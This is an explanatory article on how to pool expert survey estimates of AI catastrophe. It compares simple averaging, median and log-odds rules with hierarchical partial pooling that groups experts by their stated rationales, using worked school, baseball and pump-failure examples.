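# Grouping experts by their stated reasons when pooling survey estimates of AI catastrophe

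## Expert surveys, Delphi studies and partial pooling

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to estimate the probabilities of events for which data are scarce. Engineers use it to study dam erosion, and regulators use it for food safety. In recent years researchers have also asked people who work on artificial intelligence how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as millions of deaths or human extinction. The estimates in these surveys are often far apart, and readers usually want one number. Statisticians use the term "pooling" for combining the estimates into that number.

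Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each kind of AI risk they knew about. The worst level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception, hacking or weapons design) was 21.5%, assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards.

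Pooling is harder when some respondents reason alike. If two researchers read the same argument, accept it and each answer 30%, it isn't obvious that the second answer adds anything. Some statisticians therefore propose grouping experts by the reasons they give and using a pooling method that accounts for the similarity within each group. Whether this is a good way to pool estimates of AI catastrophe depends a lot on what the answers mean and what the pooled estimate is for.

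### The probability of something that happens once

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, distinguish two things an expert may mean by a probability. One is a relative frequency, such as the share of pumps that will fail in a certain kind of flood. The other is a degree of belief, roughly the odds the expert would accept in a bet. Only the degree of belief applies to a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe, because there is no collection of similar Earths where AI arrived and the catastrophes could be counted. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, doubt that such a collection makes sense for one-off events even as a thought experiment.

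This makes the answers very hard to score. Suppose one expert says 5%, another says 40%, and 2030 passes without a catastrophe. The first expert gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 60%, so it favours the first by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence about who reasons better. Weather forecasts can be checked every day, and the dam erosion experts whose answers Wilson and colleagues re-analysed had also answered 11 questions to which the organisers already knew the answers. Nobody can write such questions about past AI catastrophes, and after human extinction no one would be left to score the forecasts. Saeri and colleagues accordingly warn that their means "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

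### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from groups without letting the loudest or most senior person dominate, as often happens in meetings. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright define the method by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary at the end.

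In the relevant version of a Delphi study, each expert first gives an estimate alone, with a written rationale. The organisers then send everyone the others' estimates and rationales anonymously, and the experts may revise their own. After two or three rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the organisers combine the final estimates, normally by taking the plain mean or median. Saeri and colleagues followed this pattern from September to November 2025. Between rounds, they showed the panel histograms of the ratings and the comments explaining them, though writing a rationale was optional. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

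Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average estimate of people who never interacted, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. That is a decent record, but many of the studies used students instead of experts and almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, instead of forecasts. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw each other's reasons changed their estimates less often than people who saw only averages, but when they did change them, they tended to move towards the truth. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting reasons from everyone, partly because people may make similar forecasts for quite different reasons.

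In a one-shot survey, unlike a Delphi study, each respondent answers once, without seeing anyone else's answer, and typically gives a number and no argument. Such surveys are cheaper and can reach far more people. Respondents also can't copy one another during the study, which removes one reason for experts' errors to go the same way. Other reasons remain. French, in *Expert Judgement*, traces correlation between experts to a common science base, similar education and similar experience, all of which predate the survey. A Delphi study produces the rationales an analyst could use to sort the experts, but circulating those rationales makes the experts' final answers less independent.

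### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

The statistical idea behind the sorting proposal is older than its use on experts and is easier to explain with schools. Suppose five pupils at Ash, 20 at Beech and 45 at Cedar sit the same test, and the school averages are 84, 68 and 60. An education office wants to know how well each school does in general.

The office could take each average at face value, as if the schools had nothing to do with one another. That is no pooling, and it puts a lot of trust in five pupils at Ash who may have had a good day. Or it could assume that the schools are all the same and give each of them the average over all 70 pupils, which is 64. That is complete pooling, and it erases whatever real difference there is. Partial pooling moves each school's estimate some of the way from its own average towards the overall one. Gelman and Hill, in *Multilevel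 linear models*, give the weight that a group's own average should get, to a good approximation, as

n / (n + W/B)

where n is the number of observations in the group, W is the variance of individual scores within a group and B is the variance of the true averages between groups. Let W be 500 and B be 100, so that their ratio is 5.

| School | Pupils | Own average | Weight on own average | Partially pooled estimate |
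|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | 84 | 0.5 | 74.0 |
| Beech | 20 | 68 | 0.8 | 67.2 |
| Cedar | 45 | 60 | 0.9 | 60.4 |

Ash moves ten points and Cedar hardly moves. If schools barely differed, B and the weights would be close to zero and the result would approach complete pooling. If schools differed enormously, the weights would approach one. In practice the analyst estimates W and B from the data too, so the data largely determine how much pooling takes place.

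A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting partial pooling models, includes baseball data that can be used to check the method against later results. After 45 at-bats in the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente was hitting .400 and Max Alvis .156, while the average across the tutorial's 18 players was about .27. Over the rest of the season, Clemente hit .346 and Alvis .200. Both moved towards the average, as partial pooling would have predicted. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there are no later results to compare them with.

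The usual tool for partial pooling is a hierarchical model, in which individual answers vary around group values and the group values vary around an overall value. People mostly want the group values when they study schools or ballplayers, but they mostly want the overall value when they survey experts, so it matters how the model weights the groups. The figure of 64 gives every pupil equal weight, so Cedar dominates it. A hierarchical model that estimates the overall value from the same numbers weights each school's average by 1/(B + W/n) and gives 68.4. Ash has 7% of the pupils and 23% of the weight. In an expert survey, a handful of people with an unusual rationale will likewise influence the result well out of proportion to their number. Wilson and colleagues consider this an advantage because it stops a large group from swamping a small one, but someone who thinks the small group is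 wrong will disagree.

Small probabilities crowd together near zero, so statisticians often spread them out by working with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.1% becomes −6.9, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%. The choice of scale can change the pooled estimate. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 9.1%.

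### Exchangeability

Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, which many classically trained statisticians cannot bring themselves to accept, according to *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a statistics blog. An analyst judges a set of experts to be exchangeable if relabelling them would change nothing she believes about their answers. She may expect the answers to differ, but before seeing them she has no reason to expect expert 17's to be higher than expert 203's.

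Exchangeable events can be dependent, though exchangeability is easily confused with independence. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag of bent coins and tosses it ten times without knowing how bent it is. The tosses are exchangeable because the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. But they are not independent for that person, because they share the coin's unknown bias, so nine heads in a row are a very good reason to expect a tenth.

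The mathematics is short. Write θ for the shared unknown and m(θ) for the average answer to expect once θ is known. If the answers are independent and identically distributed given θ, then, as *DeFinetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (2006) shows in a few lines, the covariance of any two of them is

E[m(θ)²] − (E[m(θ)])² = Var(m(θ))

Because a variance cannot be negative, the answers in such a model are either uncorrelated or positively correlated, and the correlation grows with the analyst's uncertainty about what the experts have in common. Experts can therefore be treated as exchangeable even if they are not independent. Treating them this way lets an analyst describe all the answers, including their correlation, with one distribution and estimate its centre and spread from them.

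The judgement leaves open what θ represents. A hundred coin tosses let us estimate the coin's bias, but a hundred experts' answers let us estimate whatever lies behind those answers, which could be the real level of danger or the influence of an essay that most of the experts read in graduate school.

Exchangeability also depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst who has only the numbers has no basis for telling the respondents apart. Once she reads their rationales, she would expect two people who cite the same argument to give closer estimates than two people who don't. The natural fallback is partial exchangeability, which treats experts as interchangeable within a group and the groups as interchangeable with one another. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) presents hierarchical models as a consequence of this weaker judgement.

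### Two targets for a pooled figure

People use pooled figures for two different purposes. Sometimes they want the typical opinion of experts, a fact about a population of people that a bigger and better survey would establish more firmly. At other times they want to know how likely the event is. For that purpose the statistical literature brings in a decision maker, a real or notional person who holds some belief before hearing the experts and then updates it, treating their answers as data. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, contrast this Bayesian approach with averaging, which uses the experts' numbers as probabilities in their own right. In symbols, with Q for the experts' answers,

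P(event | Q) ∝ P(Q | event) × P(event)

The hard part is specifying P(Q | event), the probability of these answers if the event were going to happen. French and colleagues note that it must account for how well experts quantify their uncertainty, what they have in common with each other and with the decision maker, and any conflicts of interest. For years nobody could find a workable form for it.

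A toy case shows how much it matters whether experts' opinions are independent. Suppose a decision maker starts with a 2% probability of catastrophe and thinks an expert is twice as likely to sound alarmed if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. One alarmed expert moves her to 3.9%. Ten alarmed experts move her to 95% if she treats them as independent, because each one doubles her odds. If all ten are repeating one argument, she should stay at 3.9%, even though the typical opinion of the ten is the same in both cases.

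The confidence interval usually reported with a survey mean indicates only how far the mean might shift with a different sample of similar experts. For the 21.5% figure, Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, computed by bootstrapping, which means resampling the respondents. A panel of 20,000 would shrink that interval to almost nothing but leave everyone about as unsure whether the catastrophe will happen.

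Even the work that proposes grouping doesn't clearly separate the two targets, typical expert opinion and the probability of the event. For quantities such as leakage rates, Wilson and colleagues treat the pooled result as an estimate of a distribution that represents the population of experts. For one-off events, they assume that the experts' probabilities centre on the true probability, and they present the result as the decision maker's own judgement. Typical opinion is a good guide to the event when that assumption holds, but not when the experts err in the same direction, because more careful averaging can't correct a shared error.

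AI surveys rarely have a specific decision maker. French and colleagues call this the textbook problem, in which experts give judgements for other people to use later, in decisions not yet specified. This makes it easy for a minister or a journalist to mistake a published summary of expert opinion for the chance of disaster.

There are four ways to handle expert estimates when many of them rest on the same assumptions. The first is to pool simply, taking one mean or median over all respondents and ignoring their rationales. The second is to group the experts by rationale and pool partially, so that a group's size affects the result less than it would in a headcount. The third is to discount shared reasoning, giving experts who depend on the same assumptions less combined weight than the same number of independent experts. The fourth is to report a separate figure for each group, on the view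 that a single number would hide the disagreement that matters most.

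## The case for simple pooling without groups

Most AI surveys already use simple pooling. The best defence of this practice is that, although a simple rule may be crude, the alternatives give the analyst more to get wrong.

### The survey of AI authors

The best-known figures come from a survey series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts had emailed 18,459 working addresses, so the response rate was 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of this size.

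The organisers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, which differed in cause or time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 15.7% | 5% |
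| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 20.5% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | not asked | not asked |

The mean in the first row is about three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. Half the respondents said 5% or less, but at least a quarter said 19% or more.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Extinction through losing control of AI systems can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways those advances could lead to extinction. Yet respondents asked about losing control gave higher numbers. Another question, which went to nearly everyone, told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely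 bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. Depending on the question, the mean ranges from 9% to 19.4%, and the median is either 5% or 10%.

Wording affected the survey's dates far more. The pooled forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues expected the two answers to be close and say they don't know why they aren't. They also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. If AI researchers reacted even slightly like that, the choice of examples would matter more than the pooling rule.

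The 2023 figures are the latest published. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the group ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Opinion may well have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the two shares are only a rough sign of a trend, and neither is a probability of catastrophe.

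### Four pooling rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be the answers of n experts. If five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the four common pooling rules give quite different results.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 16.6% |
| Median | The middle answer in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | G/(1 + G), where G = [p₁/(1−p₁) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n) | 7.2% |
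| Performance weighting | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wᵢ = sᵢ/(s₁ + … + sₙ) and sᵢ is expert i's score on test questions | 9.0% or 29.3% |

Taking the arithmetic mean is like picking one expert at random and adopting whatever she believes. That is reasonable for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) note in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that averaging also emerges as the standard solution from a few plausible requirements, for instance that if all the experts agree on a number, the pooled figure should be that number. But a few high answers can dominate the mean. The expert who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 16.6 percentage points.

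That expert could have said 99% and the median would not change. This suits an analyst who suspects that extreme answers are mostly misreadings or bravado, but much less so if she thinks the outliers may have noticed something the others missed.

Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging log-odds and converting back. It treats every expert's log-odds as an equally good reading of one quantity, with errors that cancel on that scale. As a result, very small answers carry a lot of weight. If the lowest expert says one in a million instead of 1%, the pooled figure drops from 7.2% to 1.2%, while the mean barely changes, to 16.4%. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, so the analyst has to choose a small number to replace zeros. This is a problem for AI surveys. AI Impacts would not be surprised if many of its 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent,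 and notes that this would not affect the median and would barely affect the mean.

Performance weighting assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the question of interest. The table has two results for it because the pooled figure depends on which experts score well. If the expert who said 1% gets 40% of the weight, the expert who said 2% gets 30% and the others get 10% each, the pooled figure is 9.0%. If the expert who said 60% gets 40% and the expert who said 15% gets 30%, it is 29.3%.

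None of these rules is safe in all circumstances, as Chen and colleagues show for the case of two experts. They measure the average gap in squared error between a pooled forecast and the forecast of an ideal forecaster who sees all the evidence and knows how it arose. If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying state of the world is fixed, a rule that combines log-odds keeps the gap to at most 0.0255. If the evidence may be related in any way, even the best rule has a worst-case gap of 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

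For example, two experts might each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both would correctly say 50%. Anyone who saw both coins would know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two reports of 50%. So every pooling rule has to assume something about how the experts' evidence fits together, and simple pooling does this even if the analyst never states the assumption.

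### What speaks for a simple rule

Anyone with the list of answers can check a mean or median in a spreadsheet, and two analysts will get the same result. But grouping requires the analyst to decide how many groups there are, what counts as the same reason, and where to put someone who gave two reasons or none. Any of these decisions may shift the pooled figure, and an analyst with views about AI risk could shift it in her favoured direction without meaning to.

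A fixed rule also makes it easier to compare years. The medians on both repeated extinction questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. If those figures had been pooled by group, a reader would have to check whether opinion had held steady or the sorting had changed. Many surveys also collect few stated reasons by which to group experts. AI Impacts, for example, asked only a random subset of its respondents for open-ended explanations.

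Defenders can also point to forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts and their written rationales from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They had a language model check every rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics on past cases or showing extreme confidence, and combined the results into one quality score. The correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 when the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores and accuracy over a season.

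Karvetski and colleagues tested whether this could improve a pooled forecast by comparing the mean and median of the first thirty forecasts on each question with those of the best twenty or ten under various rankings. The median generally beat the mean. Ranking forecasts by the quality of their individual rationales added little, especially to the median. The rationale scores were useful for identifying bad forecasts, whose effect the median already limits, but poor for distinguishing decent forecasts from excellent ones. The clearest gains came from ranking the forecasters, either by their accuracy in the previous season or by their average rationale score.

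Judging rationales by eye may be unreliable. Other participants in the tournament rated some of the rationales for usefulness, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores on the same rationales. Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

This is decent evidence for using the median rather than the mean, and against weighting people by a single written answer. It is weaker evidence against grouping, because Karvetski and colleagues measured how well people reasoned, whereas grouping depends on whether they reasoned alike, and thirty excellent rationales can all rest on the same assumption. Their results also don't show that simple pooling is the best available method, since selecting good forecasters improved on it. One of their two successful ways of ranking forecasters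 doesn't require a track record for the people being ranked. A survey that collected rationales on ten questions from each AI researcher could average each researcher's quality scores today, though nobody knows whether the patterns that predict accuracy about elections and treaties also predict accuracy about extinction.

### Who fills in the survey

Giving each person equal weight lets the most common outlook in the sample determine the pooled estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the mean beforehand was 50.5% and the median answer was in the 40–60% bracket, compared with a mean of 16.2% and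 a median of 5% for the AI researchers. Some of the gap may come from the later date, the use of brackets or an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. But people who choose to spend an evening on that book are clearly not a representative sample, and a simple mean cannot correct for that.

AI Impacts has a good reply for its own survey. It wrote to every author it could find at the six venues, paid respondents, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%, so alarmed enthusiasts can't explain why the median is that high.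 In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and gave higher medians for extinction, which suggests that a perfect sample would, if anything, show slightly more worry.

That settles much of the worry about who responded. But if people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers behind the 5% may not reflect any particular evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, likewise found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. One could reasonably give these people less weight. But specialists in AI safety may have chosen their field partly because they were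 already worried, in which case giving them extra weight would build the conclusion into the method. Equal weights at least avoid having to decide between these arguments.

Even with a perfect response rate, the mean would weight each outlook by the number of published AI researchers who hold it, and that number depends on things like hiring and funding. If the universities that favour one outlook doubled their hiring, the mean would change even though the danger hadn't. This isn't a problem if the aim is to describe typical opinion, but if the aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, weighting by headcount makes sense only to the extent that each extra person adds evidence.

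### Intervals that are too narrow

The same distinction applies to the uncertainty around the mean. The answers to the question about future AI advances have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With 1,321 independent respondents, the standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 15.0% to 17.4%. But suppose that each answer has an error with a standard deviation of σ, and that any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean is then

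(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If σ is 23 points, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the variance of the mean 67 times larger and widens the interval to roughly 6% to 26%. Adding respondents would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below σ√ρ, which is about 5 points here. The 0.05 is made up, and nobody can estimate the real correlation from the answers alone, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the answers together without changing their spread.

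Defenders of simple pooling reply that the narrow interval is correct for average opinion, and Grace and colleagues present it that way. The interval around their timing forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample and not to convergence among respondents. Reporting the spread of individual answers next to the pooled figure is easy, requires no groups, and can prevent most misreadings.

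### Why performance weights are hard to obtain

If some experts are better judges than others, the natural improvement on equal weights is to give more weight to those who have been more accurate. This works in forecasting tournaments. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, higher than any other indicator they tried. But those forecasters answered dozens of similar questions, most of which had answers within months, and experts have no such record on AI catastrophes.

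The obvious substitute is to score experts on AI questions that resolve soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of this kind, in which the median forecast was mostly right about a set of benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of the forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Accuracy on the benchmarks is weak evidence for these risk estimates, because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether companies will keep control of their systems or governments will step in. Those disagreements probably account for much of the difference between a 5% answer and a 40% one. Forecasters can also get short-range questions wrong. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International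 Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted.

A cruder form of performance weighting is to ask people who have forecast well on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for AI experts and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 the institute asked both groups for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters, so the choice of group makes little difference on this question. This threshold is far below extinction, though, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

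## The case for grouping by rationale and pooling partially

Grouping experts by rationale doesn't require a track record, which is much of its appeal for questions such as extinction. The analyst needs only each expert's probability and the reasons for it, and a Delphi study supplies both. In November 2023, Wilson and colleagues proposed a method they call the Bayesian Delphi. It keeps the anonymous rounds and circulated rationales of an ordinary Delphi study but replaces the plain average with a hierarchical model in which experts with similar rationales form a group.

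### Why not count heads

Wilson and colleagues write that by the last round of a Delphi study, the experts often fall into a small number of groups by rationale. They give no figures on how often this happens. Their claim that experts' judgements are correlated has more support, since earlier studies by Wilson and Farrow found strong correlations. They expect the correlation to be strongest among experts who reason from the shared evidence in the same way.

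As in the schools example, partial pooling also keeps a group from dominating merely because it is large. Suppose an AI survey has 100 respondents who expect safety techniques to keep up with AI and whose answers average 10%, and 100 who expect safety techniques to fall behind and whose answers average 50%. The overall mean is 30%. If the organisers recruit 400 more people at an event like the Harvard talk, who all reason like the second group and also average 50%, the mean rises to 43%, although nobody has offered a new reason. With partial pooling the result stays at 30%, provided that answers vary about as much within groups as between them.

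The drawback of this protection is that a single respondent can move the estimate a lot. Suppose that instead of those 400 people, the survey gains one respondent who says 99% and whose reason no one else gave. The mean barely moves, but if the analyst treats her as a third group, the partially pooled figure rises from 30% to 44%.

Wilson and colleagues also object to averages on philosophical grounds. A subjective probability is supposed to be somebody's degree of belief, but the average of ten people's probabilities is usually not what any of them believes. The Sheffield method addresses this by having experts meet, discuss their estimates and agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe, but Delphi studies try to avoid that kind of meeting. In the Bayesian Delphi, the pooled probability is the decision maker's degree of belief.

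The main competitor is Roger Cooke's classical method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, called seed questions. It scores their answers on accuracy and on how narrow their intervals are. The method assumes that experts judge independently, and it often gives all the weight to one person, which may be fine if that person is the best judge. But nobody has good seed questions for AI catastrophes, and the Bayesian Delphi doesn't need them.

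### Earlier ways of forming the groups

Statisticians have treated experts' answers as data since at least the 1970s. Hartley and French (2020) report in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* that the early Bayesian models treated all the experts as exchangeable and did not correct for overconfidence, which often made the pooled distributions far too narrow.

Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, used a hierarchical model to allow for dependence between experts. The analyst sorts the experts into "homogeneity groups", which are meant to correspond to similar backgrounds or schools of thought. They tried the model on two problems, the dose of Listeria needed to contaminate mice and the time PhD students at a particular school take to submit their theses. Slides by Albert (2013), *Combinaison de dires d'experts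 en élicitation de lois a priori*, list French and Gosling as the discussants whose comments the journal published with the paper. According to Hartley and French's summary of the discussion, the model lacked a way to correct for experts' known miscalibration and a procedure for assigning them to groups.

Hartley and French tried to fill both gaps. They group the experts by their answers to the seed questions. They rescale each expert's middle estimate on every question to lie between 0 and 1, so with ten questions each expert becomes a point in a ten-dimensional space. A clustering algorithm starts with every expert in a separate cluster and keeps merging the closest clusters, so each expert ends up in exactly one group. The analyst decides when to stop merging, either by judgment or with a statistical criterion, and then checks the clusters by eye on a simplified plot.

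This removes some of the analyst's discretion, but it assumes that people who answer the seed questions alike will also belong in the same group on the question of interest. Hartley and French accept that the assumption fails if the two kinds of question are too different. That seriously restricts the method's use in AI, for the same reason that accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence about risk estimates. The clustering also ignores the reasons behind people's answers.

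The Bayesian Delphi uses the rationales instead. Wilson and colleagues don't say how an analyst should sort them or treat an expert who gives two reasons, so the second gap that Hartley and French identified is open again. French, who took part in the 2012 discussion, co-wrote both later papers.

Analysts can also pool opinions without assigning each expert to a single group. In *Synthetic Priors that Merge Opinion from Multiple Experts*, Das, Yang and Banks model experts' opinions about rare events using the experts' background characteristics. Their most advanced version estimates the opinion of a synthetic expert, but the analyst still has to choose that expert's characteristics.

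A cruder idea is to split the panel by its answers. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, a 2025 review of elicitation for clinical trials, mentions a suggestion to divide experts into optimists and pessimists when their judgements vary greatly. The review notes that this leaves the analyst with two priors, which could lead to conflicting conclusions. Partial pooling would combine the two into one, but grouping experts by their answers can't show whether the members of a group share any reasoning.

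### The event model line by line

For a one-off event, the Bayesian Delphi uses the following model, where the sign ~ means "has the distribution":

p ~ Uniform(0, 1), or another prior

n_B ~ Gamma(a_B, b_B)

n_W ~ Gamma(a_W, b_W)

p_g ~ Beta(n_B × p, n_B × (1 − p))

p_ig ~ Beta(n_W × p_g, n_W × (1 − p_g))

In the last line, p_ig is the answer of expert i in group g. It follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean p_g, the group value, and variance p_g(1 − p_g)/(n_W + 1). Members of a group agree more closely when n_W is larger. If the group value is 40%, the answers have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points when n_W is 10 and about 5 points when n_W is 100.

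In the line above it, group values vary in the same way around the overall value p, and n_B controls how closely the groups agree. Wilson and colleagues describe n_W and n_B, which aren't counts of experts, as prior sample sizes because a beta distribution built from n earlier observations would have about the same spread.

The analyst can express her uncertainty about each number with a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers, instead of choosing a fixed value. She then updates that distribution using the answers. A gamma distribution with parameters a and b has a mean of a/b and a standard deviation of (√a)/b. The four numbers a_B, b_B, a_W and b_W are hyperparameters, which the analyst picks before looking at the answers.

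The first line is the decision maker's belief about p before hearing from anyone. Wilson and colleagues suggest the uniform distribution as one way to represent ignorance. It makes every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which is a strange starting point for an AI catastrophe because it puts the decision maker's initial estimate at 50%.

The equations have no closed-form solution, so software draws thousands of values of p that fit both the answers and the prior. Their average is the pooled probability, which Wilson and colleagues call the reconciled probability. They know of no earlier hierarchical Bayesian model for one-off events. Earlier hierarchical models for experts dealt only with continuous quantities, such as leakage rates.

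### How much each group counts

The weight each group gets is hard to see in the beta model. A version with normal distributions makes the weights explicit and shows where the formula 1/(B + W/n) from the schools example comes from. As before, W is the variance within groups and B is the variance between them, while μ is the overall value. Suppose for now that W and B are known and that W is the same in every group.

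The average of the n_g answers in group g can miss μ for two reasons. The group's own value may differ from μ, which adds a variance of B. And the members who happen to be on the panel may differ from the group's value, which adds W/n_g. The two are independent, so for the group average ȳ_g

ȳ_g ~ Normal(μ, B + W/n_g)

Given μ, the groups are also independent of one another. The value of μ that fits the averages best is the one that minimises

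Σ (ȳ_g − μ)² / (B + W/n_g)

Setting the derivative with respect to μ to zero gives a weighted average of the groups:

μ̂ = Σ w_g ȳ_g / Σ w_g, where w_g = 1/(B + W/n_g)

If B is zero, w_g is n_g/W, so each group counts in proportion to its size and the result is the ordinary mean over all the experts. Simple pooling is therefore a special case of the model, and it is the right choice for an analyst who believes that experts' rationales don't help predict their answers. If B is very large compared with W, every w_g is close to 1/B, and each group counts about the same regardless of its size.

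We can rewrite the formula using ρ = B/(B + W), the correlation between two answers from the same group. The weight is then proportional to n_g/(1 + (n_g − 1)ρ), which is the effective number of experts in the group. When ρ is 0.5, a group of eight counts as 1.8 experts and a group of eight hundred counts as just under two.

A decision maker's normal prior for μ, with mean m and variance V, enters the average like one more group with value m and weight 1/V. Because no group's weight can exceed 1/B, the experts' combined weight can't exceed the number of groups divided by B. So if 3,000 surveyed AI researchers divide into three schools of thought, the prior could still carry a substantial share of the weight, and recruiting more researchers from the same schools would hardly reduce it.

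### The pump example

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the event model with the failure of a pump in a water pumping station during a flash flood. The example comes from a British project on how flooding affects energy, water and telecoms networks. Ten experts gave probabilities at a workshop, and the analysts sorted the experts into two groups by their rationales. Wilson and colleagues simulated the published probabilities based on the real exercise.

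| Group | Probabilities | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (eight experts) | 0.33, 0.35, 0.39, 0.41, 0.41, 0.44, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 2 (two experts) | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.10 |

The plain average is 0.35 and the reconciled probability is 0.30. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher correlation within groups, which brings the weights of the two groups closer together. But if the groups were weighted equally, the result would be the midpoint of their means, about 0.26.

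Part of the gap between 0.26 and 0.30 comes from group size. The normal formula gives these results for the ten answers, leaving out the prior:

| W/B | Weight on the group of eight | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 80% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.28 |
| Close to zero | 50% | 0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues set a_W and a_B to 20 and b_W and b_B to 2, so n_W and n_B both have a prior mean of 10. In the beta model the ratio W/B is n_B/(n_W + 1), which is 10/11 at those means. The third row is therefore nearly right, and the groups' sizes raise the result from 0.26 to 0.28.

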